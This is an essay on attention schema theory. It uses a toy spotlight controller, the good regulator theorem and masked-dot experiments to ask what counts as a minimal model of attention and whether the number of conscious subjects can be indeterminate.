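# Minimal and graded attention schemas, and whether the number of subjects can be indeterminate

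## Attention, models of attention, and how they could be used to count subjects

Attention schema theory is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues at Princeton University have been developing since the early 2010s. According to the theory, a brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of that attention, the attention schema, and people believe they are aware of things because of what the model contains. An adult human's model presumably covers attention to thoughts and memories as well as to sights and sounds. A fish, or a small computer program that shifts its focus around an image, might have something so simple that it is unclear whether to call it a model of attention at all. If having an attention schema is what makes something a subject, meaning something that has experiences, these simple cases raise doubt about which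 creatures and machines are subjects, and so about how many subjects there are.

### Attention, its control, and a model of it

In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) use "attending to a thing" to mean having its representation win a competition among signals in the brain. Suppose a woman sits at a kitchen table looking at an apple, with the radio on and a phone nearby. Her eyes and ears take in far more than her brain can process in any depth. Signals from the apple grow stronger, suppress their rivals, and shape what she remembers and does next. A signal can also win without any plan to attend to it, as when the phone lights up and the flash takes over for a moment simply because it is bright.

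The woman is checking the apple for bruises, though, and her attention goes back to it. Some process in her brain, called attention control, boosts the signals that matter to the task and damps the ones that don't. Some researchers use the word "attention" only for this control, but it is better to keep attention and its control separate, because signals can also compete locally, inside an eye for instance, without control from above.

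To bring attention back from the phone, the steering process would benefit from information about attention itself: that it has slipped, how quickly it can move, and what will happen if it stays where it is. An attention schema is a simplified description of this kind, which the brain constantly updates and uses to control its own attention. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, warns against the common mistake of confusing this schema with the visual system's model, which describes the apple. The attention schema describes what attention is doing, including whether something grabbed it or the person directed it, how wide and intense it is, whether a distraction is drawing some of it off, and how it is likely to affect memory and decisions.

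### The body schema and its proposed counterpart

Graziano came to this idea from research on movement. The brain keeps a body schema, a running simulation of the body's shape, position and motion, which is why you can tell with your eyes shut whether your arm is raised. Its description of the arm includes how the joints move, the arm's inertia, and the likely effect of a command to the muscles. It leaves out where individual muscles attach and which proteins make them contract, because the brain can control a reach without that information.

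The schema can also be wrong. After an amputation, it may persist as a phantom limb. Graziano and Webb give milder cases. If you put your left hand under the table and leave it there for a few minutes, the schema no longer represents its exact position, and you will have trouble pointing to it from above with your right hand. If something nudges your arm towards a cup and the schema is not updated, you will reach too far and may knock the cup over.

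Graziano (2022), in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, matches the uses of the body schema with uses an attention schema would have. The body schema helps a person control her movements and read other people's postures, and it gives her some knowledge of her own body that she can put into words. An attention schema would likewise help her control her attention, tell what others are attending to, and form beliefs about her own mind. The likeness is closest for control. Attention moves from item to item much as a hand does, outside events can push it off course, and a controller that fails to detect the disturbance cannot correct for it.

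The argument for a counterpart rests on a principle of control engineering, which Graziano has stated at different strengths. Graziano and Webb (2017) say in *From Sponge to Human* that an effective control system needs an internal model of whatever it controls. In the 2022 paper, a controller only "benefits from" one. On the stronger version, every creature that controls its attention has an attention schema of some sort, so researchers can find schemas by finding control. The weaker version is safer, but it allows that some creatures may control their attention without a schema, so researchers have to look for the schema itself, which is harder.

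### From a control model to "I am aware of the apple"

Nothing so far has been about consciousness. A robot could make good use of a model of its arm and a model of where its camera is pointing. Graziano further claims that a brain with a model of its attention has the information it would need to describe itself as aware, and that people's descriptions of themselves as aware come from this information.

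According to the 2017 chapter, while the woman looks at the apple, her brain holds a model of it as red, round, of a certain size and with a stem. Her brain also holds a model of her, which covers her body and draws on her memories, personality and goals. Graziano and Webb think this self-model is a collection of many models, probably spread over many brain networks. Finally, her brain holds a model of her attending to the apple. This model leaves out neurons, synapses and competing signals, and roughly depicts her attention as some kind of hold on the apple, somewhere inside her, that allows her to react to the apple and remember it.

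The brain binds these models into one larger representation, which Graziano and Webb (2015) write as S+A+V, for self, attention and visual information. Thought and speech have partial access to it. Graziano and Webb imagine questioning a person with such a brain while she looks at an apple. She can identify and describe the apple, and she can say that she is a person of a certain height from a certain town. When asked how she is related to the apple, she says that she has a mental possession of it, which in ordinary English means that she is aware of it. The model contains no physical properties for this possession, so when asked about them, she says that it has none and is simply there.

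A brain that attended to the apple but had a model only of the apple could process its shape and colour accurately, but would have no basis for thinking that it was aware of anything. Graziano compares this to the brain's blood flow, which is intricate and always changing. The brain apparently has no model of its blood flow, and nobody can tell by introspection where the blood is going. Without an attention schema, people would likewise have attention but be unable to report anything about it.

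Several philosophers and psychologists have objected that all this explains why people think and say that they are conscious, but not why they are conscious. Graziano answers that people's certainty that they are conscious must itself come from information in their brains, and that such information is always simplified. He calls awareness a "caricature" rather than an illusion, because a caricature depicts something, in this case attention, which is physically real. Readers who find this answer unsatisfying can still follow the discussion of counting, but the count may then be of systems disposed to regard themselves as subjects, which could differ from the number of subjects.

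If awareness is the control model, people should be able to attend to a thing without being aware of it, but should control that attention badly, as they would control a numb arm. Experiments can test this prediction. Graziano and Webb cite a 1997 experiment by McCormick, in which a cue on one side of a screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other. People who were aware of the cue could move their attention to the other side. When they were unaware of it, their attention stayed on the side of the cue. In an experiment of their own, which they summarise in the 2017 chapter, a dot drew attention to one side of the screen and a pair of rings then masked it. People did not see the dot when the rings appeared 50 milliseconds after it, but did when the delay was 100 milliseconds. Attention to the visible dot faded gradually. Attention to the invisible dot rose to a higher peak,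 then fell below attention to the visible one. One would expect this instability if the controller had lost its model of attention. The result suggests that the theory is right but doesn't settle the matter, since the timing of the rings changed along with awareness and may have had effects of its own.

### A rule for counting

People usually count subjects by counting animals, so one dog counts as one subject. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, ask what to do if this habit is unreliable. In some patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, so each half seems to have information the other lacks. An octopus's nervous system is spread across its head and arms. Some researchers suspect that such bodies contain more than one subject each. If so, counting bodies gives the wrong number, and we have to count something else.

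Attention schema theory suggests counting one subject for each system that controls its attention by means of an attention schema. Graziano and Webb require the schema to contain enough information of a certain type. This rule is a reconstruction, since neither the 2017 chapter nor Graziano's 2020 article states a rule for counting subjects. Both are about what makes a brain claim to be aware, which is a separate question from how many subjects make that claim.

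A few of Graziano's remarks come near the question. In an excerpt from his book *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019), published by Literary Hub as *The Octopus an Alien Among Us*, he imagines an animal in which each eye and leg picks out its own strongest signals and nothing sorts them centrally. It would behave like "a collection of separate agents". But these agents would have attention and no model of it, so by the rule the animal contains no subjects. PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, the summary of a podcast interview in which he discusses copying minds into computers, mentions the "branching problem", which arises when a copy and an original both have a claim to be the same person. This problem is about identity, and it can remain unsolved even when we know that there are two of them.

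The remark most relevant to the rule is in the 2017 chapter, where Graziano and Webb allow that one brain may hold several attention schemas. A monkey might have one in the midbrain that models the turning of its eyes and head, and a richer one that models the cortex's attention to sights, memories and thoughts. They do not say that such a monkey is two subjects, which is a reason to count systems rather than schemas. Another reason is that people also model the attention of others. When the woman in the kitchen notices her son eyeing the apple, her brain forms a model of his attention, but nobody would say that her head now contains another subject.

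Counting systems, however, requires a way to tell where one system stops and another begins. If the monkey's two schemas serve two controllers, it is unclear whether those are two systems or two parts of one. One could reply that the midbrain's schema is too limited to make anything a subject. That may be true, but the reply depends on what the schema contains, so it would not help with a brain that had two rich schemas.

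Counting attention schemas has an advantage over counting selves, although selves might seem the more natural unit. According to the theory, every case of awareness involves an attention schema, whether the awareness is of an apple, a pain or a sum. In Graziano's analysis of the sentence "I am aware of the apple", the attention schema supplies only the words "am aware of", and other models supply the "I". If the self-model is a loose collection of many models, it is a poor unit for counting.

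In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, as when a person tastes cake and feels the warmth of tea in a single experience. They count subjects by which experiences are had together, whereas the rule counts control systems, and it is an open question whether the two methods always give the same number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that the number of subjects, on their definition, need not be a definite whole number, and they conjecture that the same is true on most other definitions.

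### Borderline, indeterminate, intermediate, unknown

To judge a claim like theirs, we have to separate several ways a question can lack a plain answer. One is vagueness, and the standard example is the word "bald". A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but a man whose hair is thinning at the crown is a borderline case, because the word neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to. You could know every fact about his hair, down to the position of each strand, and still not know whether to call him bald. Whether he is bald is then indeterminate, meaning the question has no definite answer. A term that allows borderline cases is vague.

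His neighbour never takes off his hat, so nobody knows whether the neighbour is bald. He may well be completely bald, and lifting the hat would show it, so his baldness is merely unknown.

An intermediate value is not the same as an indeterminate one. If hair covers exactly half of a man's scalp, the covered share is definitely one half, which lies between none and all, even if it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Schwitzgebel and Nelson draw the same distinction for subjects. A count of exactly 0.3589 subjects, if such a thing made sense, would be intermediate but definite. The count would be indeterminate if it were neither definitely zero nor definitely one, and it would not have to equal any fraction in between.

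The same distinctions apply to a candidate, meaning a system that might be a subject. Suppose nobody can say whether a certain lizard has an attention schema. If that is because nobody has studied its brain closely enough, the answer is unknown. If zoologists had traced every connection in that brain and the term "attention schema" still neither clearly applied nor clearly failed to apply, the lizard would be a borderline case. Gottlieb and Fischer assume that there is always an objective answer to how many subjects an animal contains, so they treat a puzzling count as one that nobody has yet managed to make. Schwitzgebel and Nelson disagree, arguing that nearly every naturalistic theory traces consciousness to processes that can occur in fuzzy or partly overlapping forms.

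Attention schema theory looks like a theory of that sort, and Graziano holds that consciousness evolved gradually, with no sharp beginning. But gradual change does not by itself produce indeterminacy. A quantity can grow smoothly and still have a definite value at every moment, and a smooth process can cross a sharp boundary that nobody can detect. It takes one further argument to get from gradual schemas to borderline subjects, and another to get from borderline subjects to an indeterminate number of them. Together, these arguments would have to show that if "has an attention schema" is vague, "how many subjects are there?" is vague too.

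## The least that could count as a model of attention

Before asking whether "has an attention schema" is vague, we need some idea of what it takes to have one. When the woman at the kitchen table switches her attention from the apple to her phone, her neck turns, her pupils adjust to the screen, and blood flow shifts within her visual cortex. A scientist with a scanner could work out from the blood flow roughly what she is attending to. But nobody would call the blood flow a model of her attention, because her brain apparently doesn't use it to keep track of where her attention is.

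In their 2017 chapter, Graziano and Webb require much more of a control model, which must capture the current state of the thing it models, how that thing changes, the states it might enter next, and the likely consequences. In their 2015 article, they add that a model must describe the current state of things as well as any next action it prescribes, so the brain can plan many different actions from the same description. They also expect every such model to be wrong at times. Four tests can be drawn from these remarks, each stricter than the last.

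### Four tests

Each test applies to some state of a system, such as the activity of a group of neurons or the setting of a switch. The state has to be distinct from attention itself. An arm is not a model of itself, even though its position carries perfect information about where it is.

A state passes the information test if knowing it would reduce your average uncertainty about where attention is. If *A* is the position of attention and *M* is the state, the information that *M* carries about *A* is *I*(*A*;*M*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*M*). Here *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about *A* before you know *M*, measured in bits, and *H*(*A*|*M*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Any amount of information above zero is enough, so the blood flow passes.

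To pass the use test, the state must also help steer attention. You could check this by changing only the state. If attention then goes somewhere different, the system uses the state.

The error test requires that the state can be wrong about attention while the system still steers by it. For example, the woman's attention may have moved to the phone while the state is still the one that goes with the apple. This mismatch must also make the steering go wrong. Otherwise we would have no reason to think the state stood for the position of attention rather than for something else.

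A state passes the prediction test if it, or the process that updates it, predicts what attention will do next. The prediction has to be more accurate than assuming that attention will stay where it is or go where the controller sends it.

### A spotlight with eight positions

One example is a spotlight that can point at any of eight positions in a ring, numbered 0 to 7. The lit position represents what the system is attending to, and the spotlight is supposed to stay on position 3. Occasionally a bright flash elsewhere pulls it away, as the phone pulled away the woman's attention. If all eight positions are equally likely, the uncertainty about where the spotlight is pointing is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is as much as three on-off switches can store.

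In the simplest version, nothing controls the spotlight. Each position sends out a signal that suppresses the other seven, and the light falls wherever the signal is strongest. A flash at 6 draws the light, and when it fades the light moves to the next strongest signal, which may or may not be the one from 3. This competition between signals is attention itself, not a state that describes it. A by-product, such as the warmth of the floor under the lamp, may carry information about where the light is. It passes the information test but fails the others, because nothing uses it to steer the light.

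A reflex adds a light sensor at each position, with a cable that pulls the spotlight towards it. When a flash at 6 sets off sensor 6, the spotlight swings to 6. The sensors pass the information test because they carry information about where the spotlight is. They also pass the use test because they steer it, since setting off sensor 2 by hand sends the spotlight to 2. If the spotlight jams at 3 while sensor 6 is firing, the sensor isn't wrong, because its firing depends only on whether there is a flash at 6, and there is one. The next flash will pull the spotlight in the same way wherever the spotlight is, so no mistake about its position can make the reflex misdirect it.

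The third version has a motor that turns the spotlight a given number of steps from its present position, so the controller needs that position to reach a target. It reads the position from a register, a set of three switches that stores where it last sent the spotlight. If the register holds 3 and the target is 5, the controller turns the motor two steps and writes 5 into the register. In general, the number of steps is the target minus the register's value, counting around the ring.

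Suppose a flash drags this spotlight from 3 to 6 while the register still holds 3. If the next target is 4, the controller moves the spotlight one step, to 7, and the register changes to 4. Every later move will miss by three positions until something resets the register. The person whose arm was nudged makes the same mistake when they reach too far for the cup, so the stored command passes the error test. These errors also reduce the information the register carries. If it is right three-quarters of the time, and the other seven positions are equally likely when it is wrong, about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the spotlight's position remain. The three switches then carry only about 1.5 bits of information about that position, rather than 3.

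The register takes on its new value just before the spotlight arrives, but this timing does not make the stored command a prediction. Counting it as one assumes that the spotlight always goes where the controller sends it, an assumption the prediction test rules out.

The fourth version corrects its register. A sensor on the spotlight's axle sends the controller the true position after a short delay, and the controller has a rule for how flashes drag the spotlight. At each moment it calculates the next position from its last estimate, the turn it has ordered, and the pull its rule predicts from any flash. When a flash appears at 6, the register changes from 3 to 6 and the controller orders three steps back, without waiting for the axle sensor. If the flash is too faint to move the spotlight, this order turns the spotlight from 3 to 0. The axle signal then shows the error, and the controller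 brings the spotlight back. The corrected register passes all four tests.

The last version adds general information about what attention does, namely that the system can remember and act on lit things but mostly not dark ones. If the system will need the contents of position 5 in an hour, it can light position 5 now. Graziano and Webb give the human example of a dieter who knows not to stand beside the desserts all night at a party. This version and the corrected register both pass all four tests, so the tests do not separate them.

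| How the spotlight moves | Information | Use | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | By-products only | No | No | No |
| Reflex | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stored command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only that orders succeed |
| Corrected register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected register with general information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The corrected register has most of what Graziano and Webb ask for, but it contains nothing about the consequences of attention. The stored command is at best a borderline attention schema. It records where attention should be, and the controller relies on it. But an attention schema is supposed to be constantly updated, and the stored command changes only when the controller issues a new one, never because attention has moved.

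### The good regulator theorem

We could stop looking for a minimum if anyone had proved the stronger version of the control principle, that every controller needs a model of what it controls. The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests that they did. They hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis by showing that a successful brain has to model its surroundings.

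Conant and Ashby consider a system that produces events *S* and a regulator that responds with events *R*, which together determine an outcome *Z*. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. *S* covers the bird and the gun, *R* takes place in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is a hit or a miss. They count regulation as successful when it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*). Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, and it is zero when the same thing happens every time. According to their theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum follows a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*, so it has one fixed response to each event.

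To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability to whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only when the variation doesn't affect the outcome. Removing this variation leaves one response to each event.

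For the spotlight, let *s* be the number of steps by which a flash pushes it away from 3. The best mapping is *h*(*s*) = −*s*, so after a push of three steps, the motor turns the spotlight back three. A list of eight such responses is a "model" in the theorem's sense, although it contains no record of where the spotlight is or forecast of where it will go. Sensors wired to the motor could carry out these responses. Holding the spotlight permanently on 6 would also bring the entropy to zero, although the job was to light position 3.

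Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of these limits. They noted that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is more complicated than necessary. They also tried to define "model" in general and gave up. A small replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model. A relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights departs from strict proportion, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. They found no natural point in this series at which things stop being models.

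They also compare two ways a cow regulates its blood temperature. In the slower one, the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat after the blood has cooled. In the faster one, sensors in the skin detect cold air and set off the same response before the blood cools. The axle sensor is like the slower mechanism, while the corrected register's rule about flashes shares the advantage of the faster one. But the skin's response could be a plain reflex that involves no model of blood temperature, so acting early is not enough to pass the prediction test.

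Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the claim about model-making "simply false" if making a model means working out a system's state from information about it. The proof assumes that the regulator receives the state directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input to its output could count as a model of something very complicated. Wentworth first repairs this by giving the regulator only some data from which it could work out the state. An optimal regulator without needless variation then behaves as if it had worked out the state and chosen its response accordingly, but it may produce that behaviour in some other way.

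To get a model that is inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and later receives further information that determines which problem it has to solve. He assumes that the regulator decides optimally and stores as little as it can, and that the later problems are varied enough for any difference in the probabilities of the system's possible states to matter in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to the probabilities of those states given the data.

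Suppose the spotlight's controller gets a brief glimpse of the spotlight and only later receives its target. If its sole task is to hit the target, it only needs to store the most likely of the eight positions, which takes three bits. If checking the position first is sometimes worth the effort, it also has to store how likely that position is. If its tasks vary enough, it has to store the probabilities of all eight. A reflex, which responds at once and always in the same way, doesn't need to store anything. Wentworth's result thus gives a reason why a versatile animal with limited memory might have a model of its attention. But the result describes an ideal, and a real brain may fall short of that ideal and still control its attention tolerably well.

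Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, change what it means to have a model so that their theorem covers every good regulator. They pair an agent with internal state *x* and an environment with state *y*, and call some combinations of the two states good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set *R* of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer may then treat the agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with *x* in *R*, which form the set ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*}. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always change to fit the agent's actions and the signals it receives, as a consistent reasoner's would, although the agent may forget things.

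We can treat the spotlight's controller as the agent and the spotlight as its environment. If the register holds 3 only when the spotlight is at 3, the observer can attribute to the controller certainty about the spotlight's position. If it holds 3 when the spotlight is anywhere from 2 to 4, the observer can attribute only a vaguer belief, that the spotlight is somewhere in that range. But the theorem applies just as well to a doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues discuss. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, whose beliefs change with each clue. Many systems lie in between, and Virgo and colleagues do not offer a way to separate the trivial part of a model from the rest.

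In Virgo and colleagues' approach, the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set *R* to use, so another observer may attribute different beliefs to the same system. If having a schema meant having a model of this kind, the number of subjects could depend on who was describing them. They mention possible ways to remove the observer, such as studying every possible boundary and goal, or giving priority to an organism's self-maintenance. Attention schema theory, however, is about a model that the brain uses whether or not anyone interprets it. No version of the theorem shows that every controller of attention has such a model.

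### Whether detectors represent anything

The reflex sensors carry information about the spotlight and steer it, but we can fully explain them without mentioning a model. They are detectors, states that reliably occur when a certain thing is present and that trigger a response. Philosophers disagree about whether detectors represent anything. Some hold that a detector represents whatever its function is to detect.

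William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that this counts too many things as representations. Calling something a representation should help explain how it works, but the chain of causes already fully explains how a detector works. The flash sets off the sensor, which moves the spotlight. A doorbell button links a visitor to a chime in much the same way, and saying that the button represents the visitor would not help explain how the doorbell works.

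Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, in *Structural representations* (2017), defend a kind of representation that works like a map. The parts of a map are related to one another as the places are, and travellers who use it succeed because of this match. If the printer swaps two streets, they get lost. For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, a match of this kind makes something a representation only if the system's success depends on it. They think this condition separates maps from mere detectors such as thermometers, even though the mercury in a thermometer also matches its target by rising with the temperature.

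By this standard, the stored command is a very small map. Adding two to the register corresponds to turning the spotlight by two steps, and the controller depends on that correspondence. If someone swapped the codes for 4 and 5 but left the arithmetic alone, the register would hold 5 after the spotlight had gone to 4. If the next target were 6, the controller would then order one step, and the spotlight would land on 5. Another machine might have a motor that accepts plain positions, such as "go to 6", and also log its last order in three switches. The switches would have the same contents, but nothing in the machine would depend on them. The same three bits can thus be part of a representation in one machine and an unused record in another, so counting what a brain stores would not show whether it has a schema.

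### When the proposed model is missing

These arguments leave open whether people have a model of their attention at all. The masked-dot experiment bears on this question. It is the first of three experiments in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (Webb, Kean and Graziano, 2016) that compared attention with and without awareness.

Seventy-five people looked at the centre of a screen. On two-thirds of the trials, a white dot appeared to the left or right for about 50 milliseconds. Masking rings then appeared on both sides, either immediately or after another 50 milliseconds. A tilted line then appeared on one side, and people pressed a key to say which way it leaned. The dot's position did not predict the line's. Finally, people said whether they had seen the dot.

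People respond faster to a line that appears where they are already attending. Webb and colleagues therefore measured attention to the dot by how much longer people took to respond when the line appeared on the opposite side from the dot than on the same side. They measured this at 165, 270, 380, 485 or 590 milliseconds after the dot appeared. Testing one person at all five times would have taken about seven and a half hours, so they tested a separate group of 15 people at each.

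People said they had seen the dot on 80 percent of the trials with the longer delay and 30 percent of those with the shorter one. When there was no dot, they said they had seen one 11 percent of the time. On average, the dot attracted about as much attention on short-delay trials as on long-delay ones. But attention to the dot varied strongly over time when the rings hid it (p = 0.000005) and not significantly when the rings let people see it (p = 0.61). Compared directly, the two curves differed in shape (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the shapes were the same). At 270 milliseconds, people attended more to the dot when they had not seen it than when they had.

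Each point on a curve came from a different group of people, so some of the fluctuation could reflect differences between the groups. But each group contributed to both curves, so a group that was unusual in general should have affected both. Webb and colleagues also found the same pattern when they analyzed only the trials on which people's answers agreed with the intended condition.

In the second experiment, 75 new people did the same task but weren't asked about the dot, so they had no reason to attend to it. People normally stop attending to something irrelevant and then briefly avoid attending to its location, an effect called inhibition of return. With the longer delay, attention to the dot had fallen significantly below zero by 485 milliseconds, as expected. With the shorter delay, it only faded. Comparing the two experiments, Webb and colleagues found that attention to the visible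 dot depended on whether the dot mattered to the task, while attention to the hidden dot followed much the same course either way.

In the eight-position example, attention to the hidden dot resembles the reflex, whose response to a flash is the same whatever the task. The theory's explanation is closer to the stored command. The dot draws attention, but the schema does not register this, so the controller does not make the correction it otherwise would. Graziano and Webb find a similar effect in a 2006 experiment by Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe, in which people identified letters while dots moved in the background. The dots interfered most when they were too faint to notice.

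The third experiment used no rings, so it avoided any side effects of their timing. Webb and colleagues showed 26 people a pixel at two levels of contrast, chosen so that each person would sometimes see it and sometimes miss it. They measured attention 50 milliseconds after the pixel appeared and kept only the trials on which people were certain they had or had not seen it. Raising the contrast increased attention more when people had missed the pixel than when they had seen it (p = 0.03). As the theory predicts, an outside influence affected attention more without awareness. But Webb and colleagues sorted these trials by what people reported, so something else, such as a passing change in alertness, could have affected both awareness and attention.

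Webb and colleagues argue that people's control over their attention to a thing does not improve with awareness simply because they can then decide what to do about it. Inhibition of return is usually automatic, and 50 milliseconds is presumably too short for a decision. It is harder to exclude the explanation that a signal that gets far enough into the brain for people to report it may also reach the areas that regulate attention, without any model of attention being involved. The experiments support the theory's prediction but, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge, do not prove the theory. The results also do not establish how much a schema contains, because a system with only a corrected register could show the same faults when its register failed.

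### Too easy or too demanding

Any standard for having an attention schema seems likely to be too easy to meet or too demanding. If a system only has to carry information about its attention and use it, a reflex has a schema, and so does practically everything that controls its attention. Most animals may lack one if a schema has to cover thoughts, memories and the consequences of attending.

The easy standard counts a reflex as having a model. That would make Graziano and Webb's stronger claim, that whatever controls its attention has a schema, true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. The masked-dot experiments also depend on the assumption that a model can fail while attention continues. When a register fails, the spotlight keeps moving but ends up in the wrong place, whereas when a reflex sensor fails, the spotlight stops responding to the flash. Webb and colleagues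 conclude that some control of attention remains without awareness and that only model-based control is lost. If they are right, control can exist without a model, and a schema has to pass at least the error test.

A system can pass all four tests without being complex. The corrected register needs three switches, a sensor on the axle and a rule about flashes, but no information about thoughts or memories. Graziano and Webb propose a midbrain schema that would belong to the optic tectum, a structure that directs the eyes, head and body of vertebrates towards things around them. If this schema exists, it could pass all four tests in frogs and fish as well as in monkeys, but experiments on those animals would have to show whether it does. If it does, the four tests would exclude few vertebrates, and the demanding standard would exclude many animals only because it requires more than the four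 tests do.

A standard can therefore fall between the two extremes, but the tests do not fix an exact minimum. A register can be right more or less often, and a prediction can be much better than a simple guess or barely better. Suppose the controller has its rule about flashes, but the rule is almost always wrong and the axle signal gets through only once in a thousand moves. This system hardly differs from one with a stored command. If the rule improves a little at a time and the signal gets through more often, the system eventually has a corrected register, but no single improvement looks like the one that turned a record of orders into a model of attention.

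## How much a schema must contain before its owner counts as a subject

A controller whose predictions are almost always wrong, and whose corrections almost never arrive, is a borderline case of a system with an attention schema. But a schema can be very simple without being borderline, so a creature's simplicity doesn't by itself make it a borderline subject. A model of attention can leave out most of the detail and still clearly be a model of attention, just as a napkin sketch showing only two streets and a church is still clearly a map of a town.

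### Poor schemas and borderline schemas

Suppose the corrected register has one switch instead of three. The switch records only which half of the ring the spotlight is in, positions 0 to 3 or positions 4 to 7. The controller's job is to keep the light in the half that contains position 3. The axle sensor still corrects the switch after a short delay, and a rule still predicts when a flash will pull the light across. When the switch shows that the light has left the correct half, the motor turns the light four steps to bring it back.

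This switch carries at most one bit of information about where the light is, but it passes all four tests for a model. It carries information about attention, helps steer attention, can misdirect it by being wrong, and changes before the axle signal does when a flash appears. The switch is therefore a clear case of a schema, even though a schema could hardly contain less.

A register might track a spotlight with a thousand positions and also store the light's width and brightness, yet its predictions and corrections might be as unreliable as the borderline controller's. This register would hold far more detail than the single switch, but it would be unclear whether any of that detail amounted to a constantly updated model of attention. So a detailed schema can be a borderline case even when a much simpler one is a clear case.

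So the wide range of schemas does not by itself make "has an attention schema" vague. An argument for vagueness also needs the premise that a state must have a certain level of some feature to count as a schema, and that neither the facts nor the meaning of the term fixes that level. The reliability of the corrections may be such a feature, but the number of positions is not, since adding positions to the one-switch register only makes a small schema larger.

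### Whether consciousness has degrees

A similar ambiguity arises when people call one patient, or one species, more conscious than another. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen criticised this practice in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), partly because we cannot rank individuals by how conscious they are as we can by age or height. In Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), a news report on the article, Hohwy says that a person is always either conscious or not, but can be conscious of more or less. He would rather ask whether a brain-injured patient hears the voices of loved ones at the bedside or only unintelligible noise. In *On different ways of being conscious*, an interview with Matthieu Koroma, he argues that overall states such as wakefulness and sleep are different modes of consciousness, not higher and lower levels of it.

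In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Lee argues that the best-known objections to degrees of consciousness fail. He holds that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most theories imply that it does.

Attention schema theory implies that awareness comes in degrees in at least one sense. *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) lists the ways in which awareness resembles attention, including that a person can be intently aware of one thing and a little aware of another. The woman in the kitchen may be keenly aware of the apple and faintly aware of the radio. Her faint awareness of the radio does not make her less of a subject, and a creature that was only ever faintly aware of anything would still be one. Lee could therefore be right that some subjects are more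 conscious than others even if no candidate is a borderline subject. Hohwy's remark that a person is always either conscious or not is a stronger claim, because it rules out borderline cases, and it would need a separate argument.

### How schemas differ

Schemas can be richer or poorer in at least six respects.

| Respect | Poorer schema | Richer schema |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attention covered | Eyes and head turning towards a noise | Also listening to the radio while looking at the apple, or dwelling on a memory |
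| Accuracy | Which side of the room attention is on | Which object it is on, and how strongly |
| Prediction | A flash will draw attention | Attention will linger on the flash before it can move back |
| Self | No link to a model of who is attending | A link to a model of the person, with a body and a past |
| Other minds | The owner's attention only | Also the attention of other people |
| Availability | Helps with the next eye movement | The owner can also report it and plan with it |

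The first row reflects a distinction between overt attention, in which the eyes, head or body turn towards the target, and covert attention, in which they stay still. Inward attention, to a thought or a memory, has no outside target.

Graziano and colleagues illustrate how much a model of someone else's attention can contain. A man in a coffee house is looking at a doughnut, but his attention may be on his former girlfriend, who has just walked in. If his phone rings as he is about to reach for the doughnut, an onlooker can guess that his attention will stay on the phone for at least half a second, even if he doesn't answer, and that he probably won't reach just then. To guess this, the onlooker needs to know how attention behaves as well as where the man is looking. An animal might model its own attention equally well and never apply the model to anyone else.

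We can call one schema at least as rich as another if it does at least as well in every respect. Many pairs of schemas then can't be ranked. A camera on a swivel might track its own direction to a tenth of a degree and predict well which movements will draw it away, but have no information about its internal processing. A program that works through its own notes might track which note it is using and report this on request, but be wrong one time in four. The camera's schema is better for accuracy and prediction, and the program's is better for inward attention and availability, so neither is at least as rich as the other. The two schemas that Graziano and Webb suggest for a monkey, one in the cortex and one in the midbrain, could be another such pair. They think the cortical schema would cover more kinds of attention, but allow that the two might differ in accuracy and timescale, so the midbrain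 schema might follow quick eye movements more closely.

To rank the camera and the program anyway, we would have to score them and add up the scores. Suppose the camera gets 3 for accuracy and 1 for availability, while the program gets 1 and 3. If accuracy counts double, the camera scores higher, 7 to 5, but if availability counts double, the program does, by the same margin. Attention schema theory contains no such weights. Anyone setting a minimum for being a subject would therefore have to specify which respects matter, how much of each a candidate needs, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another, rather than just a certain amount of schema.

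### Two possible cut-offs

In their 2017 chapter, Graziano and Webb partly specify what a schema must contain. They hold that whether an internal model of attention confers conscious experience depends on the information in it. Their example is the schema they propose for the optic tectum, which models eye, head and body movements. They think we would not recognise anything in such a model as conscious experience, and they regard it as an evolutionary precursor.

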